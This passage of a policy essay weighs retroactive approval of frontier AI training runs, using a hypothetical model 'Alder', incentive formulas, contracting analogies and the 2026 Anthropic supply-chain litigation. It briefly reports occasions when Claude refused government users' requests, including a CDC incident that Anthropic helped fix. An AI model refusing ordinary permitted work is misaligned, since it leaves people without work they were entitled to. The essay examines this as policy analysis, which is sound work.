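It is fair to make some allowance for developers caught by a changing rule. The Sanders and Casar bill would have the department's secretary adjust the compute threshold every year, so it could change during a training run. Suppose a developer plans a run of 9 × 10^24 operations and the threshold falls from 10^25 to 5 × 10^24 halfway through. The developer would then break the law by finishing a run it had started lawfully. But lawmakers can foresee this case and exempt runs already in progress, so that there is no breach to excuse.

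Honest mistakes are harder to write rules for. A model planned at 9.5 × 10^25 operations can fall above or below a 10^26 threshold, depending on whether later training counts. If the developer and the authority count differently, they may not find out until the model is finished. Making the developer delete a harmless model over a reasonable disagreement seems excessive.

The reply is that a developer so close to the threshold should have asked. If the authority routinely forgives developers that didn't ask, fewer will ask. It could encourage questions about counting by answering them within a few days, and by treating a developer that asked and got no answer more leniently than one that never asked.

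Late approval would also let the authority rely on test results instead of forecasts. A rule that barred the authority from considering those results could keep a useful model off the market because of a mistaken forecast.

Tests on the finished model mainly show whether it is safe to use from now on, not whether training it was a reasonable risk. If 100 developers each do a training run with a 1-in-100 chance of catastrophe, about 99 of them will be able to present a model that did no harm, even though they all took a risk that the law was meant to prevent. The Court of Justice made a similar point about Derrybrien when it ruled that a remedial assessment is not equivalent to one made before consent. A late review of Alder should therefore also examine who had access to the weights and what its agents did during training.

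Late approval could also bring hidden models under supervision. If admitting to an unauthorised run means deleting the model and going to prison, a developer has a strong reason to hide it. The authority then can't check the model's security or learn who is using it.

Tax authorities have faced the same difficulty. From 2009 to 2018 the US Internal Revenue Service ran programmes for people who had hidden money abroad. More than 56,000 taxpayers came forward and paid $11.1 billion in tax, interest and penalties. In return they could usually avoid prosecution, but the service did not treat their earlier concealment as lawful. An AI authority could likewise reduce penalties for developers that disclose unapproved work, without approving that work retroactively. It should announce a closing date, because developers that expect another amnesty have less reason to use this one or to seek approval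 beforehand.

### Reasons to refuse it

Opponents of late approval worry that reviewers will feel pressure to approve a model because money has already been spent on it. Some of this pressure is political, since a refusal after training can lead to job losses and anger investors. But even an official who feels no pressure and makes no error can reach a different decision after the money is spent than before.

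Suppose Alder would bring the public benefits worth $300 million, at an expected harm of $250 million, and training costs $84 million. Before training, the balance is

$300 million − $250 million − $84 million = −$34 million,

so the official refuses. After training, nothing can recover the $84 million. The balance is now $300 million − $250 million = $50 million, so the same official approves the same model. By spending the money first, the developer has turned a refusal into an approval.

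Under a clause like the NRC's on spending, the official would decide as if the developer had not yet spent the $84 million, and would refuse. Refusing gives up $50 million of benefit in this case, but it removes a reason for other developers to rush. However, an official influenced by the spending can easily give some other reason for approving.

People may also come to treat a fine as a price. *A Fine Is a Price* (2000), by Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini, describes a study of ten Israeli day-care centres. Six of them began charging parents a small fine for collecting their children late. Late collections roughly doubled and stayed high after the fine ended. Once fined, parents seem to have felt that they were buying a service rather than imposing on the staff.

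A large company is more likely to make such a calculation openly. In 2021 the gene-sequencing company Illumina bought the cancer-test maker Grail while the European Commission was still reviewing the deal. When the Commission fined Illumina €432 million in 2023, it said the company had weighed the risk of a fine against the fee it would owe if the deal collapsed. The Court of Justice ruled in 2024 that the Commission had lacked the power to review the merger, so the fine no longer applied. The case is still some evidence that companies weigh the likely fine for breaking a standstill against the cost of obeying it.

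The usual answer to companies treating fines as a business expense is to make the fines large enough to deter them, or to add penalties that they can't treat that way. Supporters of late approval can also point out that a high fine still deters companies, even if nobody feels ashamed to pay it.

Late approval is also unfair to rivals that waited. If two developers finish similar plans in March and only one waits 90 days for permission, the other could earn an extra $450 million at $5 million a day. The one that waited probably won't wait again. Ardagh Glass made a similar complaint about a competitor whose factory was already selling bottles without permission.

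An authority can remove much of this advantage. It could suspend a model released early for as long as its head start lasted, or take the profits from that period. EU courts do something similar when they charge interest on state aid paid before approval. But the authority can't take back what the developer's staff learned from the model, or any successor that the model helped to build. If these are worth more than the early sales, a rival that waited for approval is still worse off.

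### When an early start pays

A developer deciding whether to start early has to guess whether the authority will approve the model later. Let q be the chance of late approval, B the gain from starting early, S the spending the developer loses if the authority refuses, and F a fine it must pay in either case. Starting early is better than waiting if

qB > (1 − q)S + F.

The left side is the expected gain. The right side is the expected loss from a refusal plus the fine. Solving for q gives

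q > (S + F) ÷ (B + S).

Suppose B is $300 million, S is $500 million (including staff and reserved chips as well as the computing used) and F is $50 million. The developer starts early if it thinks the chance of late approval is higher than

550 ÷ 800 ≈ 0.69.

Starting early gains an expected $90 million if the chance is 0.8 and loses an expected $150 million if it is 0.5. The table changes one number at a time.

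| Case | Early start pays if the chance of late approval exceeds |
|---|---|
| Original numbers | 0.69 |
| Fine of $150 million | 0.81 |
| Fine of $300 million | 1.00, so never |
| Only $84 million of spending at risk | 0.35 |
| Gain cut to $50 million by holding the model back | 1.00, so never |
| Gain of $600 million because a rival has also started early | 0.50 |

A fine equal to the gain from training early removes the incentive to do so, because the developer can't profit even if approval is certain. The minimum fine in the U.S. Senate bill S. 2938 would be too small to do this. If it applied to 90 days of early training, the developer would still start early whenever the chance of approval was above about 0.74. The European Commission could fine model developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover. That maximum would exceed $300 million for any company with a turnover above $10 billion.

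Cheaper training makes developers more likely to start before they have permission. A developer that risks only Alder's $84 million in computing has much less to lose from a refusal, and it will start early even when it expects the authority to refuse more often than not. A regulator that relies on the threat of refusal would therefore have to raise its fines as training costs fall. Developers are also more likely to start early when a rival already has, since waiting then means losing customers as well as time, so tolerating one breach could lead to several more.

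Because q is the developer's own estimate of the chance of late approval, a rule against late approval reduces q to zero only if developers believe the rule. If they do, they can expect to lose $550 million by starting early, or $500 million without a fine. A developer that thinks officials will give way once the model exists and customers want it may still put q at 0.75 and start. A strict rule that officials have already broken once may deter less than a moderate fine that they always collect.

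The formula also assumes that the authority always finds out. Suppose instead that it never grants late approval, but detects an early start with probability d. An undetected developer keeps the $300 million gain, while a detected one loses $550 million. Starting early pays if

(1 − d) × 300 > d × 550,

which holds whenever d is below about 0.35. Even an absolute ban on late approval would fail if developers thought they had a two-in-three chance of escaping notice. For a run as conspicuous as Alder's, the chance of detection should be much higher than 0.35. It could be lower for a smaller run spread over several sites.

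The formula leaves out harm to people outside the company, so an early start can be profitable for the developer but terrible for everyone else. It also treats q as fixed, although early spending may raise the chance of approval. With the original numbers, a rise from 0.60 to 0.75 turns an expected loss of $70 million into an expected gain of $50 million.

A developer may also need the same authority's permission for its next model, which gives it a reason to behave well that a calculation about a single model leaves out. The people who make the decision also have different incentives from the company. An executive willing to risk $50 million of shareholders' money might refuse to risk a year in prison.

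## How frontier AI differs from ordinary government contracting

Contracting rules can let work begin early because a false start mostly wastes money, and the rules specify in advance who bears the loss. Starting work on a frontier model early can also harm people who had no part in the decision. Some contracting tools would still be useful for AI, but each would need changes.

### Three contracting devices rewritten for AI

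The rule on pre-award costs would let Alder's developer train the model at its own risk while the authority considers the application. If the developer puts the chance of refusal at 20%, it expects to lose $16.8 million of the $84 million it spends on computing. A grant applicant that starts early and is refused bears nearly all of the resulting loss itself, so it has good reason to weigh that risk carefully. But suppose training Alder also carries a 1-in-1,000 chance that someone steals the weights and does $100 billion of damage. The developer can mostly ignore the expected harm to outsiders, even though at $100 million it is about six times the developer's own expected loss.

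When a developer trains a model at its own risk before approval, officials can still refuse, and the developer pays for the wasted computing if they do. This arrangement doesn't determine whether the training is safe enough to begin. An authority would have to add conditions that a grant agency doesn't need, such as inspecting the developer's security before the first capable checkpoint exists.

A letter contract has limits of 50% on liability and 40% on work. In an AI version, the authority might let the developer train Alder up to 6 × 10^25 operations, half the planned total. Officials would test a checkpoint at 40%, or 4.8 × 10^25 operations, which the cluster reaches after about 14 days, and then decide whether to allow the rest of the training.

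Half the money is half the financial exposure, but half the computation is much more than half the danger. Training compute at the frontier has grown about fivefold a year, so it doubles in

ln 2 ÷ ln 5 ≈ 0.43 years,

or about five months. A half-trained Alder would have used as much computation as a frontier model from five months earlier. A thief might need to train the copy a little further to bring out its abilities, but it would be well worth stealing. To keep the first stage two years behind the frontier, the authority would have to stop it at a twenty-fifth of the total, which Alder's cluster reaches in about 33 hours.

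An AI developer would also have to stop at the ceiling until the authority decided, whereas a contractor keeps working when talks on the final terms fail. Defense officials have often missed the deadline for settling the final terms of letter contracts, so a limit that officials can extend by doing nothing would probably not last.

For frontier AI, ratification would mean approving a model after its release. One condition for ratifying a contracting commitment is that it would have been proper if an authorised officer had made it. This condition carries over well, since an AI authority could ask whether it would have approved Alder on the day of its release.

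But ratification usually protects a company that relied on a government employee's word. The closest AI equivalent is a developer that releases Alder after a White House aide gives it a "green light" by telephone, although only the authority can approve the release. A developer that never asked has a much weaker claim. Ratification also lets the company get paid, which is usually all that remains to be done. Late approval of Alder would make the release lawful but do nothing about harm already under way.

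### Hosted models and published weights

A late refusal is useful only if someone can still withdraw the model. Anthropic could shut down Fable 5 within hours in June because it controlled access to the model. Suppose instead that Alder's developer publishes the weights on 1 March and the authority refuses permission on 11 March, after 10,000 downloads. The authority can fine the developer and order it to take down the file. Even if 99% of the people who downloaded Alder deleted it, 100 copies would remain, and any of their owners could post the file again.

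Some models fall between these cases. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes Claude Gov, a version of Anthropic's model for national security agencies. Once the model is running in a national security system, the government can remove it, but Anthropic can't access it or directly see how the Defense Department uses it.

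| Where the weights are | Who can end the model's use | What a late refusal achieves |
|---|---|---|
| On servers the developer controls | The developer | Access ends, though users keep the answers they already have |
| On a customer's closed network | The customer | The model goes if the customer removes it |
| Published for download | Nobody | The developer pays a penalty, and the copies remain |

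An approval rule could therefore allow late approval of a hosted release in some cases, such as an honest mistake about a threshold, but never for published weights.

### Knowledge, money and suppliers

A contracting officer who approves work in advance knows most of what matters, including the price, the delivery date and often the terms of similar contracts. If an $80 million estimate is half the true cost, the error adds another $80 million. An authority that reads Alder's training plan can't forecast the model's abilities nearly as well, and no clause can cap the damage if those abilities prove dangerous.

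Government customers avoid this problem by buying finished models. According to evidence in the California case, the Defense Department and its main contractors test each new Anthropic model thoroughly before deploying it. Tests like these could support a decision about whether to release a model, but not whether to train it, because they happen after training.

Ordinary contracts can harm outsiders too. For example, a company that builds a munitions plant for the Army could poison a river. But the company needs environmental permits as well as the contracting officer's signature, so the contract isn't the only safeguard against that risk. An American developer needs no comparable permit before it trains a frontier model, so an AI rule modelled only on contracting would leave outsiders unprotected.

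Contracting rules also depend on the applicant wanting the government's money. In July 2025 Anthropic won a two-year Defense Department agreement worth up to $200 million, or up to $100 million a year. Alder, at $5 million a day, would earn $100 million in 20 days. Its developer might therefore do better to give up such a contract than to accept a condition that delayed release by a month while a rival took the customers.

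An agency that distrusts a cleaning company can hire another, but only a handful of companies make frontier models. FedScoop's *Anthropic, Google and OpenAI land GSA contract for governmentwide use* reports that the General Services Administration (GSA) added those three companies' products to its main purchasing schedule in August 2025. With so few developers, the officials who judge a model may need it for their own work, which makes it harder for them to keep refusing approval.

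### Pressures that carry over

Despite these differences, officials who approve AI models would face some of the same pressures as contracting officials. A developer whose rival is about to launch would ask for provisional permission, much as a military office with a deadline asks for a letter contract. In both cases, the half-finished work then becomes a reason to approve the rest, unless officials must ignore money already spent, as the NRC must.

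Officials also exceed their authority in both government contracting and frontier AI regulation, and companies that rely on them can suffer for it. Like a contractor, an AI developer should get written permission from an official authorized to give it.

Exceptions need written conditions too. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on 5 June, provides a usable example. It directs agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies on military and intelligence AI. An agency head may waive this requirement where national security requires it, but for no more than a year, and must report the waiver in writing to two White House advisers within 30 days. An AI authority could similarly let named hospitals or software defenders use a hosted version of Alder during a review, with permission expiring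 automatically after 60 days.

### The supply-chain dispute with Anthropic

The federal government buys frontier models and reviews them, and its dispute with Anthropic shows how the two roles can conflict. Anthropic's terms barred the Defense Department from using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the department demanded a contract allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two.

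On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it did not, he said, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, which lets the department bar a supplier from its own systems and from contractors' work for the department. Or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to supply Claude without the restrictions, which would have meant treating the company as essential to national security. The two threats make more sense as bargaining tools than as a judgement about whether Claude was safe.

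Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could have commercial dealings with Anthropic. The formal designation followed on 3 March, under two statutes.

Judge Rita Lin, who heard the California case, found that Emil Michael, the official negotiating with Anthropic, had also written the risk assessment used to justify the designation. The department's rules assign that assessment to its under secretary for intelligence. Michael completed it one business day after Hegseth's announcement. The day after the designation became final, he told Anthropic that the two sides were "very close" to a deal.

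Lin inferred from the timing that officials had produced the record to justify a decision they had already made. By contrast, the department had spent 18 months vetting Anthropic before granting it a top-secret facility clearance. Requiring officials to give written reasons offers little protection if they can write them after deciding, so an AI authority would need to keep its reviewers separate from the people who negotiate purchases.

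Hegseth's ban on commercial dealings also clearly exceeded his authority, since the government conceded that no statute supported it. The ban was potentially far more powerful than the loss of a contract. Anthropic gave unrebutted evidence that reinstating the measures could cut its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". Even $2 billion would be 20 times the yearly value of its defence agreement.

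The department had a reasonable concern as a customer. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, argues that the court gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when a supplier keeps control over lawful military uses of its product. Thayer's organisation, the America First Policy Institute, supports the administration's position. Lin agreed that the department may choose another supplier, but she objected to measures that went much further than declining to buy.

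### The litigation at the end of 2026

The two statutes led to opposite results. On 27 August Lin ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism and denied the company a fair process. She also found that the first statute, which concerns the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system, did not cover the company.

The second statute, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage "or otherwise manipulate" a product. On 25 September, the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the designation under that law by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* (2026) explains that the majority counted training Claude to refuse certain tasks as manipulating it, and required no bad motive.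 The judges also rejected the retaliation claim because they thought the department had acted over a contract term, not Anthropic's opinions.

The majority relied partly on occasions when Claude had refused government users' requests. That evidence is weaker than it sounds, because in the incident the government cited repeatedly in California, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem.

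The ruling could still complicate any safety rule. An authority might require Alder's developer to train the model to refuse pathogen requests, while a purchasing department treats the company's ability to build in refusals as a security risk. A safeguard required by law would probably be easier to defend than one the company chose. But every developer shapes its model through training, so the majority's reading gives officials wide discretion. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson wrote in dissent that a contractor would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat, according to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*.

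On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). Such requests usually fail, but Morse thinks the court will probably grant this one because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026).

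Lin's permanent injunction blocks the first designation, but the second remains in force. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) warns that defence contractors may have to find and report any use of Anthropic's products in their government work, and stop it if the department tells them to.

### Federal contract terms for AI

GSA tried to write a similar demand into its own contracts. Its first draft clause, published on 6 March, would have licensed the government to use a supplier's AI "for any lawful Government purpose". Mondaq's *GSA's New AI Clause* (2026) quotes another provision that a system "must not refuse" to produce outputs because of the supplier's discretionary policies. After heavy criticism from industry, GSA pulled back from the broad licence in a June draft, according to Mondaq's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback*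 (2026).

The final clause took effect on 19 October. Mondaq's *GSA Issues Final Rule On Large Language Model Procurements* (2026) explains that it applies only when a language model is a material feature of what the government is buying and will receive or produce government data. The clause still overrides the supplier's commercial terms. GSA issued it as a deviation from its existing regulations, and formal rulemaking is due to follow.

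When a material change weakens a model's safeguards, makes its output materially more biased or degrades its performance, the clause requires the contractor only to notify the government within seven calendar days, according to FedScoop's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*. The government may suspend its own use of the model at any time.

NSPM-11 is stricter. It requires national security agencies to ensure, through contracts or other means, that no company can block, disable, degrade or materially modify a system the agencies depend on "without Federal Government knowledge and approval". This amounts to a prior approval requirement for changes to military AI.

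The rule is meant to keep a supplier from switching off a system during a military operation, but it could also delay safety repairs. Suppose Alder's developer discovers that a simple trick makes the model explain how to produce a pathogen. It can retrain the public version or add a filter the same day, but it might have to wait for an official to approve the change to the military version. A contract could avoid this delay by allowing emergency safety fixes on defined grounds. The developer would notify the government immediately, and the government would decide within a few days whether to keep the fix.

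### Contract conditions as a pre-approval rule

An agency could refuse to buy from any developer that releases a frontier model before a government review is complete. It could also require developers to have their security approved before each large training run. A company that broke these conditions could lose its contracts, and one that falsely certified compliance might owe triple damages under the False Claims Act.

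Presidents have used contracts to regulate before. In 1965 President Johnson required federal contractors not to discriminate in employment, even in jobs unrelated to the contract. But a later president can easily remove such a rule, as President Trump did when he revoked Johnson's order in January 2025. Courts can also limit these rules. When President Biden required contractors' employees to be vaccinated against Covid-19 in 2021, several federal courts blocked the order because they thought it probably exceeded his powers over procurement. A condition covering every model a company trains, including those it never sells to the government, could meet the same objection.

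Contract conditions would not constrain developers that don't sell to the government or that would rather lose a contract than delay a release. The existing GSA clause would also do little about training or internal use, because it concerns systems the government is buying.

Developers of open-weight models are even harder to reach. PSC (2026), an association of government contractors, objected that the June draft's duties on upstream suppliers were unworkable for them. The final clause passes duties down only to subcontractors that handle government data. FedScoop quotes Bruce Andrews of the chipmaker Nvidia, who had argued that obligations should "follow the data, not the model's authorship".

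That is a sensible way to protect government records, but a rule on safe release has to bind the company that makes the model. A contractor could download Alder's published weights and run them for an agency on its own servers. Alder's developer would handle no government data and sign no contract, so the clause would not bind it. A foreign company could also publish a dangerous model's weights, and cancelling the contractor's order would not recall the copies already downloaded.
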